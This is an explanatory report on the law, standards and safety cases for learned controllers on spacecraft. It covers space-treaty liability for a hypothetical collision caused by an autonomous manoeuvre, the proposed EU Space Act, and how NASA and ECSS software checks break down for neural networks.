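An AI system called Solo will coordinate the spacecraft and operate its instruments, including a NASA light sensor for studying the Sun's influence on space. Solo runs on top of AstroForge's existing flight software, which is deterministic and based on physical models. The company's chief executive, Matt Gialich, argues that mining asteroids would take many probes, which would be difficult and expensive to steer by hand. AstroForge lost its Odin probe in 2025 after communication problems.

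The company is introducing Solo in stages. On an earlier mission, DeepSpace-2, Solo is to run in "shadow mode", making decisions from real data without carrying them out.

If Autonomy-1 has a working receiver, its operators can in an emergency break their own rule against sending commands. Without one, they could not command it at all, as with DART's design. The international Radio Regulations require a spacecraft to carry equipment that lets people stop its transmissions by command, which is a reason to expect at least a minimal receiver.

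The difference matters because Autonomy-1 will fly in Earth orbit, among other people's satellites. A tracking centre might predict a collision two days ahead. That gives a person plenty of time to respond, but only if the spacecraft can receive the warning or detect the danger itself.

People cannot always override the automated systems that control spacecraft. Human override should still be available wherever people have time to act and taking over would not create a worse danger. In other cases, the person who set the system's limits or left out the command receiver should be accountable for the result.

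### What the space treaties require

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, including those of companies. The state must authorise a company's activities and supervise them continuously.

The treaty does not define "continuing supervision". The United States could plausibly supervise Autonomy-1 by reviewing its design, monitoring its telemetry and keeping the power to penalise AstroForge. A stricter reading would require the ability to stop the spacecraft. The wording does not settle which reading is correct, but the stricter one would rule out any mission in which events happen faster than a radio command can arrive, including a landing on Mars.

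Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by a space object if the state launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Several states can therefore be "launching states" for the same satellite. If a company in Luxembourg pays for a satellite to be launched from Florida, the United States is a launching state, and Luxembourg probably is too.

The Liability Convention of 1972 sets different standards depending on where the damage happens. For damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, liability is absolute, so the launching state must pay even if nobody did anything wrong. Thorough testing of a learned controller would not remove this liability. The best-known case arose in 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union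 paid 3 million.

Under the Liability Convention, a launching state is liable for damage to another state's spacecraft only if the damage resulted from its own fault or "the fault of persons for whom it is responsible". The Convention does not define fault. Liability for damage on the ground does not require fault, because people there have not chosen to take part in spaceflight and can do little to protect themselves, whereas satellite operators accept some risk.

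### A learned manoeuvre that causes a collision

Suppose a company in state A owns a satellite that orbits at an altitude of 550 kilometres. A warning arrives that a piece of debris will pass dangerously close the next day. The satellite's learned planner fires the thrusters to change its speed by 1 centimetre per second, without anyone on the ground approving the burn first.

Over a day, a small change of speed along the orbit moves a satellite by roughly three times the change multiplied by the time:

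3 × 0.01 metres per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.6 kilometres

The satellite avoids the debris, but its new path crosses that of a satellite from state B. The two satellites collide at about 10 kilometres per second, and both break up.

If a fragment later injures someone in a third country, A and B are both absolutely liable to that country, which can claim the full amount from either. To claim for the loss of its own satellite, B has to prove fault. B must find that fault in what a person, a company or a government did, because a neural network is not a person for whom A is responsible.

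| Possible fault | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Engineers never tested the planner on crossings with working satellites | Training and test records |
| The operator let the planner act without checking the new path against known satellites | The log of checks, and the tracking data available at the time |
| The operator did not tell others about the planned burn | Messages between the operators |
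| State A licensed the satellite without asking how the planner had been tested | The licence file |
| B's operator had moved its own satellite without telling anyone | B's own logs |

The last of these would weaken B's claim, or defeat it.

Investigators could start by feeding the recorded inputs into the same version of the network. If the inputs contained an accurate position for B's satellite and the planner crossed its path anyway, the fault is probably in the design or the testing. But if B's satellite had moved 12 hours earlier and nobody had passed on its new position, the planner may have made a reasonable choice from outdated information.

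B also has to show that the fault caused the damage. Suppose the operator skipped the check on the new path. Investigators can run it afterwards with the data available on the day of the burn. If it gives a one-in-500 chance of hitting B's satellite, a careful operator would have stopped the burn, so the omission caused the collision. If it gives one in 10 million, a careful operator would also have gone ahead, so the omission did not cause the collision.

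This requires A's operator to have kept the inputs and the exact software version, and to hand them over, but it does not require a verbal explanation of the network's output. B's position is weakest here, because the Convention gives it no power to demand A's records. B has to present its claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. If the two states cannot agree within another year, either can ask for a three-member Claims Commission, though none has ever sat. The commission's decision is binding only if both states have agreed that it will be.

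A collision in February 2009 suggests how such a dispute might go. Iridium 33, a working US satellite, and Cosmos 2251, a defunct Russian one, destroyed each other about 790 kilometres up. Cosmos 2251 could not manoeuvre, and Iridium 33's operator could have moved it but had no clear warning. Neither government made a claim under the Convention. Iridium 33 had flown on a Russian rocket, so Russia was arguably a launching state for both satellites.

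In September 2019, ESA moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite. SpaceX said that a bug in its paging system had kept its staff from seeing that the risk of collision had risen. If the satellites had collided, the messages between ESA and SpaceX would have been the most useful evidence of fault, and investigators would not have needed to examine a neural network.

Two years later, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had to avoid Starlink satellites twice. It said that in one case the satellite was manoeuvring continuously in a way it could not predict. The United States replied that the risk had not reached its threshold for an emergency warning. A learned planner could make this problem worse if its operator does not publish planned burns, because other operators would have no rule for predicting them.

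### Competing views of fault

Legal scholars disagree about whether the Convention can handle such cases. Many consider it adequate, because people can be at fault for what they did before the flight. On this view, training a planner badly or flying it without safeguards is negligent, just as failing to maintain a thruster is. It is hard to establish how much care is enough, because no binding international rule specifies how to test a learned controller. A court or commission would have to rely on guidelines, engineering standards and the practice of other operators.

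A narrower view is that a state is at fault only if it breaches an international duty, such as the duty under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty to act with "due regard" for other states' interests. This simplifies the inquiry because nobody has to establish what an engineer knew. But the existing duties are so general that proving a breach may be no easier than proving negligence.

Other scholars would judge the manoeuvre itself. If a competent human controller with the same information would not have ordered the burn, the operator would be at fault, however well it had trained the network. B would not have to examine the training, and operators could not use the network's complexity as a defence. However, a planner that causes far fewer collisions than people do may still occasionally make a mistake that no person would make, and its operator would then be at fault even though it had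 chosen the safer system.

Some want the launching state or the operator to pay for any damage an autonomous spacecraft causes, regardless of fault, perhaps through compulsory insurance. They argue that a learned system may do harm nobody could have foreseen, and that the victim should not bear the loss. Critics reply that states would have to agree to change the rules, and that the change could favour a careless operator with human controllers over a careful one with automated avoidance. A few writers have suggested giving AI systems legal personality. That would help victims only if somebody gave the system money to pay them, and it could let the system's builders escape liability.

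The first view seems right for most single accidents, because the table of possible faults contains many human decisions. It works less well for very large fleets. If a million satellites made 113,000 manoeuvres a day and each manoeuvre left a one-in-10-million chance of a collision, there would be a collision about every 88 days on average, even though each manoeuvre was reasonable. A victim would struggle to prove fault in any one of them. The operator's choice of total risk and the government's decision to license it deserve scrutiny instead. The case for liability without fault is strong for fleets of this size.

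### The proposed EU Space Act

Detailed traffic rules would make fault easier to judge, and the European Union has been trying to write some. The law began as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 25 June 2025. Technology's Legal Edge's *First Glance at the 2025 Draft* (2025) gives 2030 as the year the law would start to apply.

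The requirements in the Council of the European Union's draft *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (compromise text of 30 March 2026) do not single out AI. They are meant to be technology-neutral, so they would apply equally to a learned planner and a hand-coded one. The member state where a launch takes place would certify and supervise its safety. For satellites, the state where the operator has its main establishment would usually do this. The draft gives these states the role partly because they are normally launching states under the Liability Convention, and so would have to pay if their supervision failed.

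The most relevant part is a proposed Article 65a on what to do when two spacecraft may collide. eh.at's *Sustainability in Orbit*, an analysis from an Austrian law firm, compares the article to the right-of-way rules for ships and aircraft. An avoidance manoeuvre would have to give the utmost weight to protecting crewed vehicles and avoid creating an unreasonable risk of a new collision. It would also have to reduce the original risk to at most a tenth of the level that triggers a manoeuvre. If operators act at a risk of one in 10,000, for example, the manoeuvre would have to reduce it to one in 100,000 or less.

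If both spacecraft are registered with the EU's collision-avoidance service, their operators would first try to agree on a manoeuvre. If they could not agree, the service would recommend one. Operators would also have to report planned manoeuvres and produce daily forecasts of their satellites' orbits. Spacecraft that fly above 400 kilometres would have to be manoeuvrable, so that they can respond to an alert "without delay". A spacecraft that accepted no messages from the ground could hardly meet that duty unless it detected the danger itself.

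In the collision between A and B, B could cite specific duties under such rules. A burn that avoided the debris but obviously endangered B's satellite would break the rule against new risks, and an unreported burn would break the reporting duty. The rules would not bind a state outside the EU under treaty law, though a commission might treat them as evidence of good practice. Their effect would also depend heavily on technical standards that do not exist yet.

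The Act was still a proposal late in 2026. Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act* reports that the Cypriot chair of a ministers' meeting on 29 May said there was "still a great deal of work to do". A progress report from the Council of the European Union that month listed disputes about the Act's scope, duplication of national procedures and operators from outside the EU. Member states had also asked how the Act would affect their liability under the space treaties. In July, *EU Space Act* (Nacimiento, 2026) described a growing debate over how far to harmonise national rules.

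The European Parliament has been more supportive. On 19 November its industry committee backed the Act by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and voted to open negotiations with the member states (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*, 2026). The United States has opposed the draft's reach over foreign companies (Faleti, *US Sends Team to Challenge Proposed EU Space Act Over Extraterritorial Reach*, 2026). SatNews reported on 8 December that EU governments had rejected a third rewrite of the Act (*EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act*, 2026). The Parliament cannot pass the law alone, so the governments' refusal makes an early agreement unlikely. Until there is one, European operators remain under national space laws, which exist in 13 member states.

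### The EU AI Act and product liability

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has little effect on spacecraft. Its strictest duties, which include automatic logs and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as machinery, and in listed kinds of infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic. Spacecraft are on neither list. A satellite network that carries public communications might count as critical digital infrastructure, and an AI safety component used to operate it could then be high-risk. A learned controller on a science probe would almost certainly not qualify as high-risk. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes and those built solely for scientific research.

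The start date of these duties has also been uncertain. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

The EU's new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult for the victim. Such powers would help B's government in the collision case, but the directive only compensates people for injury and for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for business, so it does not cover the owner of a commercial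 satellite. It could help someone on the ground who was injured by a piece of a defective spacecraft.

### US launch licensing and people on board

In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a rocket or bring a spacecraft back to Earth. The FAA's safety rules mainly protect the public, and they limit expected public casualties to one per 10,000 launches. The licence does not cover what a spacecraft does in orbit. The Federal Communications Commission licenses a private satellite's radio and reviews its plans to limit debris, but neither task involves checking how well a learned controller flies.

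People on board have less protection than people on the ground. Since 2004 Congress has restricted the FAA's power to regulate the safety of crew and passengers on commercial flights. Supporters of this "learning period" argue that a young industry needs freedom to try different designs before regulators can know which rules would help. A 2024 law extended the period to 1 January 2028. Until then, the FAA can restrict a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on a licensed flight, or nearly done so. The FAA might therefore have to wait for an accident or near miss before it could write a rule for learned controllers.

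Rules from 2006 already offer some protection. An operator must keep the cabin air fit to sustain life and consciousness, and the operator or the crew must monitor and control it. Before carrying passengers, the operator must also verify the vehicle's hardware and software together, including in a flight test. One successful test flight could satisfy that rule, although it would be weak evidence about rare failures. The operator must warn passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and passengers sign away their right to sue the government.

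Astronauts on NASA missions are better protected than private passengers because NASA imposes its human-rating rules by contract when it buys a flight. The override rules, with their exceptions, therefore apply to NASA astronauts in commercial capsules. Private passengers benefit from the same design when they fly in a capsule that the company also sells to NASA. In a vehicle that NASA has never bought, whether a person can overrule the software depends on what the company decided to build.

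## Standards and the safety case

Lawmakers leave most technical detail to engineering standards. Developers use these standards to plan what evidence to produce before a launch, and reviewers use them to judge whether that evidence is enough. The main space standards were written for code that people write line by line. Some of their checks still work on a trained network, but others are easy to pass and show almost nothing.

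### How conventional flight software wins approval

European engineers start by asking how much harm the software could do. Under ECSS-Q-ST-80C, Europe's standard for the quality of space software, they assign it to one of four criticality categories. As ECSS explains, the category depends on how severe the worst failure would be and on whether something else would prevent the harm:

| Worst effect of a failure | Category without other protection | Category with other protection |
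|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major damage to the mission | C | D |
| Minor | D | – |

The protection can be hardware, other software or a procedure for operators. Protective software takes the category that the main software would have had without it. For example, a network that runs a function whose failure could kill a crew belongs in category A on its own. If engineers add a safety cage that would prevent the deaths, the cage goes into category A and the network into category B. The strictest checks then apply to the cage, which is usually short enough to pass them.

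NASA asks a yes-or-no question instead. Under NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), software is safety-critical if it contributes to a hazard, controls a safety-critical function, or detects or limits the harm. A safety cage therefore counts as safety-critical too. For such software, NASA's requirements include:

- Traceability in both directions. Engineers link each requirement to the hazards, the design, the code and the tests. A reviewer can work forwards to check that every requirement has code and a test, or backwards to find code that nobody asked for.
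- Full test coverage. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule with two conditions that must both hold, this takes three tests: one with both true, and one with each of them false in turn.
- Simple code. A component's cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one, must be 15 or lower unless a manager approves an exception.

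NASA also requires independent verification and validation on some projects, including crewed ones. The organisation that does this work must be independent of the developers in its technical judgement, management and funding.

### Where the checks break down

A small neural network passes the coverage and complexity checks easily. The code that runs it has a few nested loops and one decision, which checks whether a unit's total is above zero. Its complexity is about five, and a single test will almost certainly achieve full coverage, however dangerous the weights are. Developers can ask NASA for an exception when full coverage is impossible, but here they can achieve it and still have almost no evidence that the network is safe.

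Traceability fails more obviously, because engineers can trace the requirement "keep the camera at least 20 degrees from the Sun" to the reward function, the training runs and the tests, but not to particular weights. They also cannot work backwards from the weights to find behaviour outside the requirements. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), by a task force of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, acknowledges that tracing requirements into an AI model "may be impossible".

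Several other rules also suit neural networks. NASA requires projects to test any loaded data that affects how the software behaves and to keep it under version control, which covers a network's weights. Projects must also validate any simulator that they use to qualify flight software. This matters more for a learned controller, because the simulator's errors can enter both the training and the tests. An independent team might find such errors if it built its own simulator rather than borrowing the project's, which would reproduce them.

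### The European handbook

ECSS published its machine learning handbook in November 2024 because its software standards did not suit systems that learn. The handbook is guidance, and each project still sets its own rules. ECSS advises projects to apply the existing software standards where they can and to use the handbook for the rest. The handbook covers software in criticality categories B, C and D but excludes A, so a network whose failure could kill someone is outside its scope unless something else would prevent the death.

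Much of the advice concerns data. Developers should divide their examples into a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set that they use only once. ECSS suggests a split of 80%, 10% and 10% for fewer than 10,000 examples, and 98%, 1% and 1% for more than a million. The size of the test set limits how low an error rate developers can demonstrate. With 5,000 examples, they would have 500 for the test, and if the network made no mistakes on them, they could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 0.6%. With a million examples, they would have 10,000 for the test, and with no mistakes again, the bound would be about 0.03%. Both figures apply only to inputs like those in the test set.

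For training, ECSS recommends starting with the simplest model that might work and comparing it with a solution that uses no machine learning. Developers should record the data, the software versions and the reasons for choosing a model, so that others can repeat the work. After training, they should test the network separately on difficult subsets, such as dark images, and on inputs unlike its training data. If they then compress the network to fit a flight computer, they should repeat the tests, because compression changes the network's outputs.

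ECSS also lists neuron coverage, an attempt to replace ordinary code coverage. In the simplest form of neuron coverage, a set of tests achieves full coverage if it activates every unit in the network at least once. This criterion is weak. In the two-neuron docking network, a single test at 2 metres achieves full coverage but doesn't check the speed at any other distance.

The handbook focuses on supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from a collection of examples. Reinforcement learning gets less than a page, mostly on the difference between methods that build a model of the environment and methods that do not. A network trained by trial and error has no fixed collection to split, because its own actions determine which situations it meets. The handbook gives no detailed method for checking a reward function or deciding how accurate a simulator must be, and developers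 of these networks need both. They can still use its advice on operating domains, closed-loop robustness and safety cages. The InnoCube team used the advice on safety cages.

Two later efforts leave this gap open. ESA is funding KP Labs, Airbus and its own technology centre to extend the handbook and work towards an industry-wide standard. The project will test its methods on telemetry fault detection, camera-based navigation and Earth observation. All three are mainly problems of perception or diagnosis, so the results may not help much with learned controllers.

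NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems*, a short article from February 2026, recommends checking training data, testing continuously, keeping thorough records and adapting verification to the probabilistic nature of AI. These are sensible aims, but the article sets no thresholds and is not a standard. It also describes AI systems as continuing to learn after deployment, which is not true of the frozen networks that have controlled satellites so far.

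### How far aviation has come

Aviation has a larger effort under way. In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee on AI. The committee began by reviewing how existing standards fall short, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). Its main project, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is a standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning.

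The standard has taken longer than planned. According to ECSS, the committee first expected to publish it in 2023. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that a draft was open for comment from 1 August 2025. In slides presented that month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. Reinforcement learning will take longer, as the work programme in EUROCAE's *WG-114* sets a target of June 2027 for a separate report on what the standard lacks in that area.

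The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to comply with the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) describes 2024 to 2027 as a period of consolidation.

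EASA divides AI into systems that assist people, systems that work with them and systems that act with more autonomy. The guidance it issued in March 2024 covers only the first two groups, and a controller that turns a satellite without human involvement belongs in the third. None of this binds spacecraft developers, but they often borrow from aviation and could adapt a finished standard.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

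Until such standards exist, a developer can make a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. For example, the developer might claim that a satellite will have enough power while it tumbles, and offer a week of measurements from its solar panels as evidence. The developer then has to explain why that week is a fair guide to the rest of the year, when the Sun will be at a different angle. Unlike a checklist, where the authority decides in advance what evidence it wants, a safety case requires the developer to choose the evidence and persuade the authority that it is enough.

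Safety cases became common in Britain after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Regulators of railways, nuclear plants and military equipment also use them.

Researchers at the University of York adapted the idea to machine learning in a method called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, which they published in 2021. It has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument:

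1. Scoping: engineers work out what the network must do for the whole system to be safe.
2. Requirements: they turn this into something measurable, such as a maximum turning rate.
3. Data: they show that the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Learning: they justify their choice of model and the way they trained it.
5. Verification: they test the network, or prove something about it, using cases that played no part in its development.
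6. Deployment: they show that the network still meets its requirements inside the real system.

If a stage reveals a problem, the engineers go back to an earlier one. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so someone still has to make the safety case for the rest of the spacecraft. It is intended mainly for supervised learning, although York researchers have since proposed a version for reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the third stage has to cover the simulator as well as any recorded data.

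### A case for a small satellite

An imaginary satellite has InnoCube's design and flight results, and its engineers have also kept version records and tested the safety cage on the ground. Their top claim is that the learned controller can turn the satellite for up to 15 minutes at a time, with at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing the satellite per turn. The owner chose that risk limit because the satellite is cheap and the experiment is valuable.

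The engineers have to make the safety case only for the operating domain. In this domain, the satellite is far from any other craft and starts each session turning slowly, with a well-charged battery. All three reaction wheels work, though each may fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on. The satellite's moment of inertia about each axis is within 15% of its calculated value. Operators are not allowed to switch on the network outside these conditions.

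| Sub-claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers have found the main hazards and set suitable limits | Failure analysis, and calculations of how fast the satellite could spin | A wheel that stops suddenly could push the spin above its limit |
| The simulator represents the operating domain | Sensor noise measured in a vacuum chamber, and varied resistance to turning | It left out the wheels' 20-second delays |
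| The network turns the satellite reliably | Simulated runs, and 13 successes in 13 turns in orbit | The failure rate could still be as high as 21% |
| The network in orbit is the one that engineers tested | Version records, and tests on the flight processor | Radiation could change a weight |
| The safety cage stops a dangerous turn | Review and ground tests of a few written rules | It has never had to act in orbit, and it uses the same gyroscopes as the network |
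| The satellite survives while idle | Solar panels on four sides | A long tumble could interrupt radio contact |

The case can succeed even though the evidence about the network is weak. Suppose the network fails on one turn in five, close to the upper bound, and that every failure is dangerous. The cage misses one dangerous turn in 1,000, and an idle satellite is lost once in 10,000 times. If these failures are independent, the chance of losing the satellite on a turn is

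0.2 × (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0002

or about one in 4,500, which meets the target. But suppose that on one turn in 1,000 a gyroscope fault misleads the network and the cage together, and the satellite is lost. The total chance rises to about one in 820, and the top claim fails. Better training of the network would barely change this result, while a second, independent way to measure the spin could.

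AIAA points out that a frozen network responds the same way whenever it is given the same state, so it has no failure rate in the sense that a worn bearing does. "One turn in five" can mean only that one turn in five puts the network in a situation it handles badly, and the figure would change if operators requested different turns. AIAA thinks engineers probably need another measure of risk for autonomous systems, though there may not be one that suits them all.

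### The same controller on a crewed capsule

If the engineers retrained the same design to control a crewed capsule's orientation as it docks with a space station, the claim that the craft survives while idle would no longer hold. A capsule 5 metres from the station and closing at 0.1 metres per second will reach it in 50 seconds, whichever way it is pointing. If the cage could only switch off the network, almost every network failure would become an accident, and the chance of an accident would be about one in five.

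The claims about hazards and the simulator also fail. The old hazard list does not include a second vehicle or people, and a limit on spin does not prevent a docking port from arriving at the wrong angle. The old simulator does not model thrusters, fuel moving in tanks or contact between craft. The evidence that the network is reliable no longer applies either, because those 13 turns involved a different craft and different weights. The engineers can reuse their methods for showing that the network in orbit is the one they tested, but they have to apply them to the new network.

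Rebuilding the safety case requires a backup controller that can finish the docking or back away safely. If the backup fails once in 1,000 times and the other figures stay the same, the chance of a fatal failure is 0.2 × (0.001 + 0.001) + 0.001, or about one in 710. That is nearly four times the one in 2,700 that the steering software would be allowed if it were given a tenth of NASA's limit on crew risk. Using separate sensors to remove the shared fault would reduce the chance to one in 2,500, still slightly too high. If the network also failed only once in ten times, the chance would be one in 5,000.

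With this design, 29 trials without a failure would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the network fails less than one time in ten. Demonstrating the whole requirement by flights alone would take thousands of trials. Engineers must also show that the cage and the backup each work 999 times in 1,000, and that they do not fail together with the network. They can support those claims with analysis and proof, because the cage and the backup are conventional programs. Under the European rules, the network's category would fall from A to B only if that protection were good enough.

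The capsule's safety case must also show that the crew can take over in time, a claim the original case did not contain. NASA requires at least two separate operator actions to override a software function, which guards against an accidental touch of a switch. The engineers would have to show that, when the capsule is near the station, an astronaut can notice the problem, decide what to do and complete both actions before it arrives.

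### Arguing for what people already believe

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that people write them to support a decision they have already made. A Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the previous year. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the case should have revealed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a hot air duct. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

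Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, generalized the criticism in 2011. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson argued that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases prevent accidents.

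The InnoCube results could easily encourage this bias, since 13 successes out of 13 look impressive in a summary. A reviewer looking for failures that could destroy the satellite might start with a gyroscope stuck at zero. The network would receive a reading of no rotation and keep applying torque, and the cage's check on turning rate would not detect the fault. The limits on wheel speed would still work, because they use different sensors. But if the wheel for the satellite's long axis went from its limit in one direction to its limit in the other, it would change the satellite's spin by about 48 degrees per second. The engineers would then have to show that the antennas can survive more than twice the permitted 20 degrees per second.

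Defenders of safety cases reply that Nimrod had a bad one. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases made shorter, easier to understand and renamed "risk cases", rather than abolished. Defenders also argue that a checklist relies on an unstated argument that anyone who completes it has a safe system, and that an argument is easier to criticise once it is written down. Some defenders now require authors to record every serious doubt beside the claim it threatens, and to answer it or accept it openly.

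Recording doubts answers much of Leveson's criticism, provided that somebody has the time and incentive to look for them. Appointing an independent adviser does not guarantee this. The Nimrod project had one, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had not done the job properly. A project could pay a separate team to find reasons not to fly, and judge that team by the problems it finds. Leveson's point about evidence remains valid, because researchers have done little to compare safety cases with other methods.

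### New standards or stricter use of old ones

Everyone in this debate agrees that some existing checks do not work for neural networks, but they differ on what to do next. The aviation committee wants a new standard. According to SAE International, the committee began with a gap analysis to establish why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. A shared standard would let a regulator compare networks and would stop each project team from deciding for itself what counts as enough evidence.

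The argument for applying existing rules more strictly is based on past accidents. Schiaparelli had an unmeasured sensor flag, and DART's simulator had a faulty receiver model. Properly applying ordinary rules about testing components and validating simulators might have prevented both losses without a new kind of standard. A learned controller depends on those rules at least as much.

AIAA is wary of both approaches. Its task force argues that authorities already demand some tests that take great effort and add little safety, and that new assessments could add to them. It would rather choose each check for its "return on assurance", meaning the confidence gained for the cost, and manage risks instead of trying to prove a system safe. A less thoroughly assured system can still operate safely within tight limits. The task force suggests trying this in pilot projects that agree their criteria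 with the certifying authority beforehand. Kerianne Hobbs, who leads the task force, develops run time assurance, the approach that benefits most from this advice. However, the worked case for the small satellite supports her reasoning. A project under pressure could still describe any expensive test as a poor return.

Existing rules are probably enough for most of what surrounds a network, including hazard analysis, version control, simulators, safety cages and backups. Projects need new rules for the network itself, especially for judging reward functions, deciding how closely a training simulator must match reality, and measuring how much of an operating domain the tests have covered. Writing those rules too early is also risky, since a standard based on simple neuron coverage would let the tiny docking network pass after one test.
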